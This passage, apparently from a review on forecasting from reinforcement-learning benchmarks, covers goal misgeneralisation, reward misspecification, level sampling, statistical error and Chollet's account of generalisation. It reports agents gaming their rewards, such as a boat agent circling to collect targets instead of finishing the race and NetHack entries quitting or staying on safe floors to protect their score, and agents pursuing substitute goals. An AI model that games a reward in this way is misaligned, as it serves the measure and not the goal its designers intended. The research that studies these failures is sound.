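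Researchers can sometimes find this fault by reading the policy, without changing the environment. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent whose policy is a decision tree, a readable set of if-then questions. The goal and some lava never moved during training. Reading the tree showed that the agent had not learned to seek the goal, and the agent got stuck when the researchers moved the goal or the lava. This is a weak example of goal misgeneralisation, because getting stuck is closer to a loss of skill than to the capable pursuit of something else. Large networks also have no such set of questions to read.

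The fixed feature can be a ratio of objects as well as a position or a colour. In Langosco and colleagues' keys-and-chests game, each chest takes one key to open and only chests carry a reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth collecting. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely gathered every key before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display.

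In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found a similar effect from the length of training episodes. Their agent earned points for collecting apples and could pick up shields against monsters. After training in 25-step episodes, it kept collecting shields in a 200-step episode long after the monsters were gone. An agent trained in 100-step episodes switched to apples. Another of their agents learned to visit places in the right order alongside an expert partner. When the partner visited them in the worst possible order, the agent followed it and did far worse than a random policy, even though it could observe the penalties.

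### The diversity hypothesis

Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL vision*, searched for features in a network trained on CoinRun for about 2 billion steps. A feature here is a pattern of activity that responds to something in the picture. In the third of the network's five convolutional layers, they found features that a person could recognise as detectors of coins, enemies, buzzsaws and so on. When they edited the network to remove the buzzsaw feature, the share of levels in which a buzzsaw killed the agent rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while deaths from other causes hardly changed.

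They found few such features in the other layers. The early layers seemed to have memorised particular combinations of colour, and the late ones mixed objects together in ways that were hard to interpret. The CoinRun generator randomises the arrangement of objects, but it uses only a handful of pictures for them and never changes the rules. This led to the diversity hypothesis, which holds that interpretable features tend to form at a given level of abstraction if, and only if, the training data vary enough at that level. A network can work without a general way of recognising something that the generator does not vary.

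To test the idea, Hilton and colleagues varied the number of training levels and trained two networks for each number. Two researchers then judged how interpretable eight features of each network were. Each range below covers the four judgements for that number of levels, one by each researcher for each network.

| Training levels | Held-out levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
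| 100 | 63% | 4–53% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 10–21% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 54–90% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 70–96% |

The trend is clear, but the judgements were noisy. For one network trained on 100 levels, one researcher gave 52.5% and the other 8.75%. The judges could partly guess how many levels a network had trained on, and they stopped once the trend seemed clear. The experiment also varied only the number of training levels, so it does not directly test the claim about separate levels of abstraction. When the researchers randomised the pictures of the objects, one of their methods for visualising features worked no better than before. They call the hypothesis "highly unproven".

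A recognisable coin detector in the network also leaves the agent's goal uncertain. Hilton and colleagues point out that coins and long walls both appear at the end of every CoinRun level. Suppose the estimated chance of success should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view. The network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall, with much the same effect. These versions would differ only if a coin appeared without a wall or a wall without a coin, which never happens in CoinRun.

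### Whether more randomisation is enough

These may be faults of particular generators, which designers can repair by varying more features. The 2% result supports this view, as does a CoinRun experiment by Shah and colleagues. In that experiment, the coin could be anywhere in the right-hand fifth of each training level, and the agent learned to collect coins anywhere in the level.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, tested how much variation in training levels agents need to learn the intended goal instead of a substitute. They built three maze games and changed the share of distinguishing levels, where the two goals require different behaviour. With ordinary random sampling, a share of 1% was enough in the game where the substitute was a dish that usually held the cheese. In the other two games, one with cheese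 in a corner and one with keys and chests, agents pursued the substitute until the share reached about 10%.

Let returns range from 0 to 1, and let $\alpha$ be the share of training levels that are distinguishing levels. An agent that pursues the substitute goal perfectly loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level and nothing on the others, so its average loss is at most $\alpha$. If training stops once the average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, and $\alpha \leq \varepsilon$, this agent meets the stopping criterion. If 1% of training levels are distinguishing, it loses at most 1% of the maximum return.

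Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose choosing training levels by regret, the difference between the best possible return on a level and the agent's own. An agent that ignores misplaced cheese has high regret on levels where the cheese is misplaced, so it trains more on them. They prove that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the smallest achievable worst-case regret is also within $\varepsilon$ of optimal under any mixture of the levels considered. In the corner game, all their regret-based methods produced the intended behaviour at a share of 1%, where random sampling failed.

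In practice the methods have to estimate regret, because nobody knows the best possible return on most levels. In keys and chests, one method did worse than random sampling when it relied on the best return seen so far. The methods also had trouble finding very rare distinguishing levels unless they could create new levels by editing existing ones. An earlier method, PAIRED, estimates regret by comparing two agents. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that when PAIRED's inventors tried it on simulated robots, the level-choosing program seemed to distinguish between the two agents, and it made the task harder for one and easier for the other.

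So wider randomisation works for features that a designer has thought to vary, or that a search program can make the generator vary. Langosco and colleagues knew that the coin's position was constant before they moved it. A designer who randomises that position still leaves the coin's colour, the direction of travel and the physics of jumping fixed. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still used the moved coin to illustrate goal misgeneralisation.

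### A ceiling that the score does not reveal

Constant features lead forecasters to predict transfer too early. Suppose an agent can get safely through a share $s$ of new levels, and its shortcut happens to lead to the intended goal on a share $g$ of them. If the two are independent, it succeeds on a share $sg$. On held-out levels from the original generator, $g$ is 1, so the score measures only $s$. On a different set of levels where $g$ is 0.4, improving $s$ from 80% to 98% raises success from 32% to 39%, and further improvement in $s$ cannot raise it above 40%. A forecaster who extrapolated the held-out score would predict a date for 90% success on these levels, but agents trained on levels from the original generator would never reach 90%.

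Success may also jump past the ceiling in a single training run if the developers add a few randomly placed coins to the training levels. Forecasters could not have predicted this jump from the earlier curve.

A test with moved coins can mislead in the other direction, by understating an agent's skill. The agent that runs past the coin has kept its ability to jump and dodge, but a score near zero doesn't reflect that. Such a score is too pessimistic for forecasting when agents will have a skill, though it is the right one for forecasting when people can leave agents to do the job alone.

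If the diversity hypothesis is right, a failure to transfer from generated games may also be weak evidence about agents trained on richer data. A generator varies only what its programmer chose to vary, whereas photographs differ in lighting, angle, background and much else. Forecasts based on agents trained only on games would then predict capabilities later than they arrive in agents trained on richer data.

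### NetHack's score as a reward

Goal misgeneralisation can occur even when the reward is exactly what the designers want. A separate fault arises when the reward encourages the wrong behaviour. Dharna and colleagues describe the best-known case, which comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that also gives points for hitting targets. An agent learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It never finished the race but scored 20% more than human players on average.

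NetHack, a dungeon game first released in 1987, poses this problem on a larger scale. The player has to fetch an amulet from the bottom of a dungeon of around 50 floors and bring it back to the surface. The game generates a new dungeon each time, so memorising routes doesn't help. A program can easily detect a win, but wins are so rare that an agent rewarded only for winning would have nothing to learn from. Researchers therefore usually reward increases in the game's score, which counts kills, gold and depth, among other things.

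In 2021 a competition at the NeurIPS machine learning conference invited both trained agents and hand-written programs to play the game NetHack. Its organisers ranked the 631 submissions by number of wins, then by median score. No agent came close to winning the game, so the median decided the order. *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) reports a median of 5,300 points for the top-ranked entry. A player needs at least 12,200 points to win, and winning human games average 6.98 million.

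The game gave each player a random character, and weak characters pulled the median down. Some entries stayed on the top floors, where the monsters are less dangerous, but many of their characters starved because they had not explored enough to find food. Others quit once they reached a certain score. The best entry in the neural-network category quit 46% of its games. Hambro and colleagues concluded that many teams had put score ahead of progress, and suggested a new measure based on achievements.

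Dharna and colleagues describe these agents as having learned to stay near the top and kill monsters. This may overstate the role of learning, because hand-written programs took the top three places overall, and the best neural entry used hand-written rules to decide when to fight and when to explore. The competition is good evidence that the score rewards staying near the top, but it doesn't establish how often a learning algorithm learns to do this by itself.

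A forecast based on the score would soon have been wrong. The best neural entry had a median score of roughly 1,800, nearly five times that of a 2020 baseline. If the median had kept growing fivefold every year, it would have passed 12,200 around the end of 2022. But *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2026) still described the NetHack benchmark as unsolved in April 2026. Passing 12,200 is also weak evidence that an agent is close to winning the game. One in 20 of the competition winner's games with the Valkyrie, a strong character, scored over 30,000, and these agents were still far from a win. Using the average winning score as the threshold instead would have put the forecast date about four years later at the same growth rate. Including the hand-written programs would have made the forecast less reliable, since their high scores are not evidence of what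 agents can learn.

The score can also understate a player's skill. Some NetHack experts try to win with as few points as possible. A player can finish some of the Infocom text adventures in the *TextQuests* (2025) benchmark, such as *Moonmist*, without getting the maximum score.

Matthews and colleagues reward their agents for uncovering new parts of the map. An agent can collect points on the first floor forever, but that floor's map is finite, so the agent must eventually descend to uncover more. Plain PPO trained on this reward still entered an early side branch of the dungeon in fewer than half of its games, probably because it had learned to always descend and never turn back. A method that could shift between several rewards explored both branches.

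Depth alone would be a poor measure too. *Agent Plasticity* (2026) describes a game in which the language model Claude Opus 5.5 dug straight down to the eleventh floor with a beginner's character and died there with a score of 576. Some researchers now report two measures. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026), for example, trains agents on the score but also reports a progress measure from BALROG, a set of games for testing language models.

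### Rewards for complete success only

Designers can avoid rewarding the wrong behaviour by rewarding only the final goal. However, this makes training harder, as PPO's failure on single hard Procgen levels showed, and it also distorts measurement.

Suppose an agent must get all ten steps of a task right. If it gets each step right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability $p^{10}$. If $p$ rises from 0.5 to 0.6 to 0.7 in three successive years, the completion rate rises from 0.1% to 0.6% to 2.8%. A straight line through the first and last of these rates reaches 50% about 35 years later. But if $p$ keeps rising by 0.1 a year, the completion rate reaches 50% in less than two and a half years. Early forecasts based on an all-or-nothing score therefore put success too late, and the eventual rise in the score looks sudden even though the underlying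 skill improved at a constant rate.

*The World Won't Wait* (2026), a benchmark of games that keep running while the agent decides what to do, uses partial credit for this reason. An agent's score is its furthest progress as a percentage of a target (3,200 pixels in the Mario game), capped at 100. This picks up early improvement that a pass-or-fail score would miss. But an agent that dies just after its furthest point keeps all its credit, and a score of 100 does not necessarily mean it has won the game. A forecaster who read 100 as mastery would again predict too early a date.

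## How levels are sampled and scores averaged

A benchmark score is an average over test levels, training runs and often several games. Researchers decide how many of each to use, which levels to draw and how much weight to give each game. These decisions can change which agent scores highest.

### Seeds and distinct levels

Suppose a generator makes ten yes-or-no choices, such as whether a door is locked, and both answers are equally likely each time. It can produce only $2^{10}$ = 1,024 levels, however many seeds there are. If a researcher draws 500 training levels at random and then a test level, the chance that the agent has already met the test level is

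$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{1024}\right)^{500}\approx 0.39$$

An agent that has memorised its training levels and can solve 20% of all others would score 51% on this test. Uneven choices increase the overlap between training and test levels. If each choice goes the same way 90% of the time, the generator still has 1,024 possible levels, but it produces a few of them very often, so the agent will have seen about 92% of the test levels in training.

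Moulin and colleagues had this problem in the simple maze environment where they predicted held-out scores from network weights. The environment has so few possible levels that they added small random variations to the agent's observations to make the test levels new. The observations then differ from those in training, but the walls may be in exactly the same places. An agent that has memorised a maze may well tolerate a little noise, as Zhang and colleagues' agents tolerated sticky actions.

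Separating levels by their content is safer than separating them by their seeds. *Learning Temporally Extended Skills in Continuous Domains as Symbolic Actions for Planning* (2022) does this for two puzzle games. A hash function turns each starting board into a number. Boards whose number is divisible by three go into the training set, and the rest go into the test set. The same board always gives the same number, so it cannot be in both sets. In the puzzle LightsOut, only 7 training boards and 18 test boards can be solved in one move, compared with 17,849 and 35,281 that need five. With 18 boards, one extra success raises the score by more than 5 points.

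*Tev* (2026), a generator of long tasks for AI agents, also uses hashes to check that different seeds give different environments. None of its 1,170 task descriptions shares a run of 13 words with any task in the evaluation sets, whereas two of those sets share 156 such runs with each other. This rules out copied text, but two tasks can require the same steps even when they are described in different words. *Representing and Generating Levels Over Time through Playtrace Reconstructive Partitioning* (2026), which compares level generators for games, therefore counts distinct solutions as well as duplicate levels. It cautions that the solution count is an imperfect measure on its own.

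### The mix of easy and hard levels

Suppose agent D solves 95% of easy levels and 20% of hard ones, while agent E solves 85% and 60%. Their scores depend on the mix of levels in the test:

| Share of easy levels | Agent D | Agent E |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 87.5% | 82.5% |
| 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 50% | 57.5% | 72.5% |

Agent E is three times as likely to solve a hard level, but nobody could tell that from the tie at 80%.

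Procgen tests agents on levels drawn uniformly from all seeds, as Kirk and colleagues note, so the generator's code determines how often each kind of level appears. In the maze game, for instance, every maze size is equally likely. The "easy" and "hard" settings each describe a distribution of levels, and Cobbe and colleagues point out that difficulty varies greatly between levels within each setting.

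The ranking of methods can change with difficulty. *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas, 2026) compared 14 ways of choosing training terrain for five simulated four-legged robots. Eight numbers, such as slope, stair height and gap width, define each terrain, and scaling them all down towards flat ground makes the terrain easier. For the Go1 robot, the best method at a quarter of full difficulty solved 64.0% of terrains. At full difficulty, a different method was best and solved 19.1%.

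The difficulty of the same terrains also varied by robot. After training on randomly drawn terrain, one robot solved 84.5% of the quarter-difficulty terrains and another solved 14.9%. A forecaster therefore cannot treat difficulty as a property of the level alone.

### Test levels and training runs

Two runs of the same training program rarely produce equally good agents, because each run starts from different random weights and explores differently. The score depends on this luck as well as on which levels happen to be in the test. If a researcher trains $n$ agents and tests each on $m$ freshly drawn levels, the standard error (SE) of the average score is given by

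$$\text{SE}^2=\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{level}}^2}{nm}$$

Here $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ is the standard deviation between training runs and $\sigma_{\text{level}}$ is the standard deviation between levels for a single agent. Suppose there are three runs, $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ is 8 points, and the agents solve about half of all levels, which makes $\sigma_{\text{level}}$ 50 points. With 1,000 test levels per run, the run term is 21.3 and the level term is 0.8, so the standard error is 4.7 points. Unlimited test levels would reduce it only to 4.6, while ten runs with 100 test levels each would reduce it to 3.0 with a third as much testing. A generator makes extra test levels almost free, but most of the error comes from variation between training runs, which are expensive.

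Three runs also give a poor estimate of $\sigma_{\text{run}}$, and a 95% interval that allows for this extends about 20 points either side of the average in this example. If two equally good training methods get three runs each, their averages will differ by 5 points or more about 45% of the time.

Gilewicz and colleagues tested each robot controller on 2,048 random terrains, enough to keep the error from the choice of terrains to about 1 point. They trained five controllers with each method, and the scores of those five often differed by much more. One method had a standard deviation of 8.2 points between runs on the Go1 robot. On another robot, a variant of PAIRED averaged 70.3% with a standard deviation of 26.4 points. Because its scores varied so much, its average was not significantly below the best method's 91.2%, while a method with more consistent scores and an average of 90.2% was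 significantly worse than the best.

If every run uses the same training levels, as when Procgen researchers train on one fixed set of 500, the spread between runs does not reflect how much the result depends on that particular set.

Some scoring rules reward luck. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues, 2021) describes a Procgen competition that gave each of its ten finalists three trials and counted only the best. Each trial covered 20 games, with 200 training levels and 1,000 test levels per game. The best of three trials is on average about 0.85 standard deviations above an entry's true level, so the rule favours entries whose results vary more. If scores in each game had a standard deviation of 8 points between trials, the average over 20 games would have a standard deviation of about 1.8 points, and the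 best of three would be about 1.5 points too high on average. The winner's lead of 7.9 points is much larger than that, but only 1.0 point separated second place from third, and 0.4 points separated fourth from fifth.

### Unreliable comparisons and the interquartile mean

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, studied how far such luck can mislead researchers. They trained five algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games, with two to three hours of play per game. They then repeatedly drew groups of runs as small as those in published papers and calculated each group's median score across games. The medians varied so much that the published order of two of the algorithms may have been wrong. They estimated that a reliable median would take 50 to 100 runs, while most papers had used three or five.

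"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" recommends the interquartile mean over the median. A researcher pools the scores from all runs of all games, drops the lowest quarter and the highest quarter, and averages the rest. With ten runs in each of Procgen's 16 games, this is the average of the middle 80 of 160 scores. A few extreme scores can't dominate it as they can an ordinary mean. It also uses half of the scores, whereas the median depends on at most two games.

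Agarwal and colleagues also want researchers to report an interval with every average. To get one, a researcher redraws the runs of each game at random, allowing repeats, and recalculates the average. The researcher does this many times, and the middle 95% of the resulting averages form the interval. In tests on Atari, the method worked well with ten runs per game, but with three runs the intervals were too narrow.

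One analysis of Procgen results covered six methods, with ten runs per game. For each published claim of improvement, it estimated the chance that a run of the supposedly better method beats a run of the other on a randomly chosen game. For several claims the chance was only 50–70%, where 50% would mean no advantage. UCB-DrAC, which alters the images that agents train on, had only a 40–50% chance of beating prioritised level replay, which makes agents practise some levels more than others. These figures do not refute the claims, because the measure ignores the size of an improvement. Even a method that greatly improved scores on half of the games and left the rest unchanged would get only 75%.

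Agarwal and colleagues also found that a few games dominated many Procgen averages. Papers often divided a method's score in each game by PPO's score and then averaged the ratios. *Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) used this average to report that its method, combined with UCB-DrAC, scored 76% higher than PPO on held-out levels. The combined method's score was six times PPO's in Dodgeball (10.3 against 1.7) and almost four times PPO's in BigFish, but the average gain in the other 14 games was 30%. The interquartile mean of all 16 ratios gives a gain of 28%.

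### Normalised return and unsolvable levels

When researchers divide by PPO's score, a game counts for more if PPO happens to play it badly. Cobbe and colleagues recommend a fixed scale for each game instead:

$$R_{\text{norm}}=\frac{R-R_{\min}}{R_{\max}-R_{\min}}$$

Here $R$ is the agent's average return and $R_{\min}$ is the score of an agent trained without any view of the screen. For 11 of the games, $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible return. For three others, the researchers generated many levels and averaged the best return achievable on each. StarPilot and FruitBot have no obvious practical maximum, so the researchers used the score of a PPO agent trained for 8 billion steps. A score of 1 in those two games therefore means matching that agent, and a better agent could score higher.

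On this scale, the combined method in Jiang and colleagues' results averages 0.52 and PPO averages 0.32. PPO's score in Heist is negative because its return of 2.8 is below the 3.5 of the agent that cannot see. The constants also differ between settings, so a return of 30 in StarPilot scores 0.45 on the easy setting and 0.85 on the hard one. Giving every game equal weight in the final average is also a choice, and DeepMind's XLand reports percentiles instead of a single mean.

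Procgen's generators are designed to make every level solvable but do not guarantee it. Cobbe and colleagues believe that more than 99% of levels in each game are solvable. Unsolvable levels hardly matter when agents solve 60% of levels, but a forecaster who extrapolates to 99% could be predicting an impossible score.

With other generators, the highest achievable score is lower. *LLM-BabyBench* (2025), a planning test for language models, leaves out three of the 19 level types in an older benchmark because they can produce impossible instances, such as one where the only key to a green door is behind that door. In Gilewicz and colleagues' tests, the robot Spot would cover the required distance in only 62% of cases even if it followed the movement commands perfectly, because some commands make it turn. Researchers can estimate the highest achievable score when it is unknown. Abdel Sadek and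 colleagues, whose test mazes included unsolvable ones, used the return of agents trained only on "distinguishing" levels as the highest return to expect.

### Programs that choose the training levels

Most Procgen agents train on levels drawn at random from the training set. Prioritised level replay instead uses scores to choose the next level. After each episode, it scores the level by how wrong the agent's predictions of future reward were, because large errors suggest that the agent has more to learn there. It then ranks the levels from highest score to lowest and replays them with a probability that falls steeply down the ranking. It also replays some levels that the agent has not played for a long time, because their scores are out of date.

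With the settings that Jiang and colleagues chose for Procgen, the formula gives the top-ranked level about 90% of replays at any moment, compared with 0.5% under uniform sampling from 200 levels. As the agent masters that level, the level's score falls and another level takes its place. Over ten runs per game, the method significantly improved held-out scores in 10 of the 16 games. In two simpler maze environments, it moved on to harder levels as training progressed, without difficulty labels.

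Jiang and colleagues still tested their agents on randomly drawn levels, so their held-out scores are comparable with other Procgen results. Training scores may not be comparable if researchers record them on the levels that the program selects. Agent D scores 80% when 80% of levels are easy, but it would score 35% in training if the program made 80% of them hard. The generalisation gap would then be −45 points, regardless of how much the agent had memorised. Researchers can avoid this by testing the finished agent on its training levels in their original proportions.

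Unsupervised environment design is a broader family of methods in which a "teacher" program proposes levels and a "student" agent learns to solve them. It includes PAIRED and the regret-based methods that Abdel Sadek and colleagues used against goal misgeneralisation. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) describes a version of prioritised level replay in which the program keeps creating new levels, stores those with high scores and discards the rest. The agent therefore practises on levels that may differ greatly from the generator's ordinary output.

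This can lead the agent to learn the wrong behaviour for ordinary levels. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, give the example of a self-driving car on roads that are occasionally icy, where the ice is hard to see. Suppose that driving fast earns 1 on a dry stretch and loses 5 on an icy one, while driving slowly earns 0.5 on either. If 5% of stretches are icy, driving fast earns 0.7 on average, so it is the better policy. A teacher that makes half of the training stretches icy, to give the car practice on ice, will produce a car that always drives slowly, because driving fast loses 2 on average in training. On real roads this car earns 0.5 instead of 0.7.

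They show that such a shift leaves the best policy unchanged if training still includes every kind of level and the agent can tell from its observations which kind it is in. An agent can tell this in a maze with visible walls, but not on a road with invisible ice. Their remedy lets the teacher keep choosing icy roads, but calculates the rewards and next states for training using the real probability of ice, given what the car has observed so far. This requires knowing or estimating how common ice is, and a simulator that researchers can reset to any state.

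### Criticism of how researchers evaluate curricula

Researchers usually test these methods on a small set of hand-designed levels. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) object that such levels are arbitrary, so the scores don't represent general performance. They also object that the levels don't test the main claim for these methods, that the resulting agents can cope with the worst solvable levels. They propose sampling 10,000 random solvable levels and reporting each agent's success rate on the few per cent where it does worst. In a simulated navigation task with one robot, the methods they compared had similar averages over all levels but differed clearly on the worst ones.

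Agents have to replay the levels on which they did worst before researchers score those levels. Gilewicz and colleagues illustrate why with 2,000 levels on which an agent's true success rate is always 50%. After four attempts per level, its success rate on the worst quarter appears to be 19%, but only because the agent was unlucky there. A second round of attempts would correct this.

Rutherford and colleagues also found that the usual estimates of regret tracked an agent's success rate rather than its true regret, so agents spent much of their training on levels they had already mastered. Their method selects levels by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the agent's success rate on a level. This value is highest when the agent succeeds half the time and zero when it always or never succeeds. In every environment where they tested performance on agents' worst levels, their method did best, though they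 also designed the test.

Gilewicz and colleagues added a control that many comparisons had lacked, a method that draws random terrain but keeps all of it easy. The Barkour robot succeeded on 20.9% of quarter-difficulty terrains after training on the full range of terrain, 59.5% after training on easy terrain alone, and 60.1% with the best curriculum. Nearly all of the curriculum's apparent benefit could therefore come from easier levels. The same curriculum had a larger advantage on structured terrain such as stairs and trenches, which no method had trained on, with 42.8% success against 28.3% for easy terrain alone. For three of the five robots, the best method on random terrain was not the best on structured terrain.

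### What to ask of a reported trend

A forecaster with several years of scores first needs to know whether they come from the same version of the generator. The 2018 version of CoinRun, for example, painted the player's velocity onto the image, but the version later released as part of Procgen does not, which according to Cobbe and colleagues makes the game significantly harder. A chart that combined results from both versions could show agents getting worse when only the game had changed.

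The mix of difficulties also has to stay the same. If a benchmark's maintainers raised the share of easy levels from 50% to 80%, agent E's score would rise from 72.5% to 80% without any improvement in the agent.

Record scores also depend on how many methods compete, because taking the highest score favours lucky results. If five equally good methods each have a standard error of 4.7 points, the best published score will be about 5.5 points too high on average. With 20 such methods it will be about 8.8 points too high, so the record would rise by more than 3 points just because more teams had entered.

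Finally, the intervals must cover the variation between training runs. Suppose the scores in three successive years are 40%, 48% and 56%, each with a standard error of 4.7 points. The estimated progress is 8 points a year, but the 95% interval runs from about 1.5 to 14.5. Even if the forecaster treats the latest score as exact and assumes progress is linear, agents could take anywhere from a little over two years to about 23 to reach 90%.

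## New levels and new games

A high score on held-out levels shows at most that an agent can handle new levels of a game it has practised. A forecast about unfamiliar tasks also depends on how well the agent's skills transfer to levels made by other generators and to games with different rules.

### Local, broad and developer-aware generalisation

Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) grades generalisation by how new the test situation is. Local generalisation means handling new examples from a known distribution, within one task or a well-defined set of tasks, after practice on a dense sample from that distribution. Broad generalisation means handling a whole category of related tasks without further human help, including situations that the system's developers could not have foreseen. A robot that can make a cup of coffee in any kitchen would show broad generalisation.

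Generalisation is developer-aware if neither the system nor its developers have met the situation before. In the 1960s T. G. Evans wrote a program that solved geometric puzzles of the kind found in intelligence tests. The puzzles were new to the program, but Evans knew their form and had worked out how to solve them. In Chollet's view, developers who do this have solved the test themselves.

Under Chollet's definitions, whether a system generalises when it solves a new maze from a familiar generator depends, oddly, on how its developers built it. An agent trained on that generator shows local generalisation if it solves the maze, but not developer-aware generalisation, because the developers could have produced the same maze themselves. If a programmer instead writes the wall-following rule by hand and proves that it works in every maze without loops, the program does not generalise at all,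 just as a sorting program with a correctness proof does not "generalise" to new lists. Yet a mouse that learned the rule by trial and error would make the same moves as this program and get the same score.

Suppose the floor of the maze is ice, so the mouse slides until it hits a wall. If the developers trained it on floors of varying slipperiness, ice is one more example from a known distribution, and coping with it is local generalisation. If the developers had not anticipated ice, the same success would be evidence of broad, developer-aware generalisation. If the maze looks the same with or without ice, the mouse has to discover the ice by moving and then adapt within the episode.

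In a game whose rules the agent must discover, success at the first attempt would be mostly luck, so it makes more sense to measure how much experience the agent needs. Chollet's formula for intelligence does this. In simplified form, each task contributes the average value of

$$\frac{\text{skill}\times\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors}+\text{experience}}$$

Priors are the relevant knowledge a system starts with, and experience is the relevant new information it receives in training. Generalisation difficulty is higher when the training situations provide less information about the test situations. An agent that masters a game in ten episodes therefore scores higher than one that needs a million. Nobody can calculate the formula exactly, because its terms depend on the length of the shortest program that solves a task, and that length is not computable in general.

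Even a game with unknown rules may test only local generalisation. If a program generates the rules, as in DeepMind's XLand, developers who have that program can train an agent on as many such games as they like.

### The case against a fixed generator

Chollet also introduced ARC, a set of 1,000 puzzles with coloured grids. The test-taker sees about three worked examples of an unstated rule and has to apply the rule to a new grid. People made most of the puzzles by hand, because Chollet considers a fixed generator a weakness in a test of intelligence. The argument has three premises:

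1. The generator is a short program, since a person had to write it.
2. Anyone who recovers this program can solve every task it produces.
3. The generator supplies new training data at will, so developers can buy a high score with practice.

Chollet names CoinRun and Obstacle Tower, a 3D game set in a generated tower, as tests of local generalisation only. Both test agents on new samples from a known distribution, and developers can use the generators to produce unlimited training data. Under these conditions, a system can get a high score without any broad ability.

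The claim about length is the most secure, because a 32-bit seed specifies any level once someone has the program. No level therefore contains more than 32 bits of information beyond the program itself. A designer can raise the limit by writing a richer program. Albrecht, Fetterman and colleagues (2022) did so in *Avalon*, a 3D survival game with 14 biomes and 17 kinds of animal. They still warn that success in it would not show that generalisation is "solved", because the generated worlds are far less complex than the real one.

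### Knowing the generator and solving its levels

A short program can produce hard problems, however. In the puzzle game Sokoban, which Kirk and colleagues list among the seed-generated environments, the player pushes boxes around a warehouse until each one stands on a marked square. The player cannot pull, so a box pushed into a corner is stuck. The rules take a few lines to write down, but nobody has found a fast method for solving every level. Joseph Culberson proved in 1997 that Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, which means that such a method would also give a fast way to solve a huge class of other problems, including every problem whose solutions are easy to check.

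A Sokoban generator can guarantee that a level is solvable by starting with every box on its target and pulling the boxes away at random. Reversing those moves solves the level, so anyone with the generator and the seed can still read off the solution. If the seed has 32 bits, someone without it could generate a million levels a second, try every seed in about 72 minutes and find the one that matches. A secret 128-bit seed would make this search infeasible.

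The premise that a solver can recover the program that generates the levels is true of loop-free mazes, since knowing that there are no loops is enough to justify wall-following. It is false of Sokoban with long, secret seeds, which weakens Chollet's claim that generated tests are easy to cheat on. Such tests may still measure only local generalisation, because every Sokoban level has the same rules.

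Learning agents can also fail on new levels from a generator they have trained on extensively. In *Beyond Specialization*, Jestel, Bach and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots to reach a goal without hitting anything, using a laser scanner to sense the walls. One robot trained only on mazes for 100 million steps, with new mazes every million steps. It solved just 75.1% of new mazes from the same generator. In most of its failures, it ran out of time without hitting anything.

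In a second experiment, Jestel and colleagues trained robots on mazes and three other kinds of map. Some also received directions from A*, a standard path-finding algorithm that works from a complete map. The directions raised success on mazes from 70.3% to 98.8%. Without them, the robots had no way to plan a route, and more training on the generator's maps might not have given them one. But the developers supplied the knowledge in A*, so Chollet would attribute this improvement to priors.

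### Limits on practice and the 2020 Procgen competition

To illustrate how practice can raise a score, Chollet imagines a lookup table that stores situations with the right action for each. In a new situation, it uses the action stored for the most similar one. Its ability to generalise is slight and never improves, but with enough data it could play any video game.

A lookup table of solved levels may have to be impossibly large. The hardest settings of Justesen and colleagues' generators allow about $10^{24}$ levels, and listing them at a billion a second would take about 30 million years. A stored level that is similar but not identical to the new one helps only if the two have similar solutions. In Sokoban, moving a single wall can change the whole solution.

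Organisers can also limit how much agents practise. In the 2020 Procgen competition, Mohanty and colleagues required teams to submit training code instead of trained agents. The organisers ran the code separately on each game for 8 million steps, with a limit of two hours on one graphics processor. In one track the code could train on unlimited levels, and in the other it had only 200 per game. The ten finalists averaged a normalised return of 0.69 with unlimited levels and 0.48 with 200. Every finalist did worse with 200 levels, so access to more levels improved performance, an advantage the organisers could prevent by limiting the levels.

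Developers can still adapt their code to games they know when the number of training levels is limited. The team that came second when training was limited to 200 levels used ordinary PPO with a penalty on large weights and a long search for good settings. It scored 0.53, compared with 0.20 for the organisers' own version of PPO. To make such tailoring harder, Mohanty and colleagues added four games that the teams never had access to: *caterpillar*, *gemjourney*, *hovercraft* and *safezone*.

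The organisers ran each team's code on the training levels of each of these four hidden games, then tested the resulting agent on the same game. The competition therefore tested whether a training method works on games its developers had not seen. Because each agent started untrained, the competition did not test whether an agent can carry a skill from one game to another.

The results are also weak evidence of how well agents played the hidden games. The winning score of 0.608 is an average over 20 games, 16 of them public, so a team could have reached it by averaging 0.76 on the public games and scoring zero on the four hidden ones. That is unlikely, because the hidden games had counted for half the score in the round that selected the finalists.

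Chollet proposes a test in which developers train an agent on one game and an independent judge then gives the trained agent variants that the developers have not seen. A variant qualifies only if the simplest program that plays the original game perfectly would not play the variant perfectly, which rules out new levels of the same game. The score depends on how much experience the agent needs to reach a set level of skill. For example, the judge could time how long an agent trained on 16 characters from the game Dota 2 takes to learn to play new ones.

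### Inside and outside the generator's ranges

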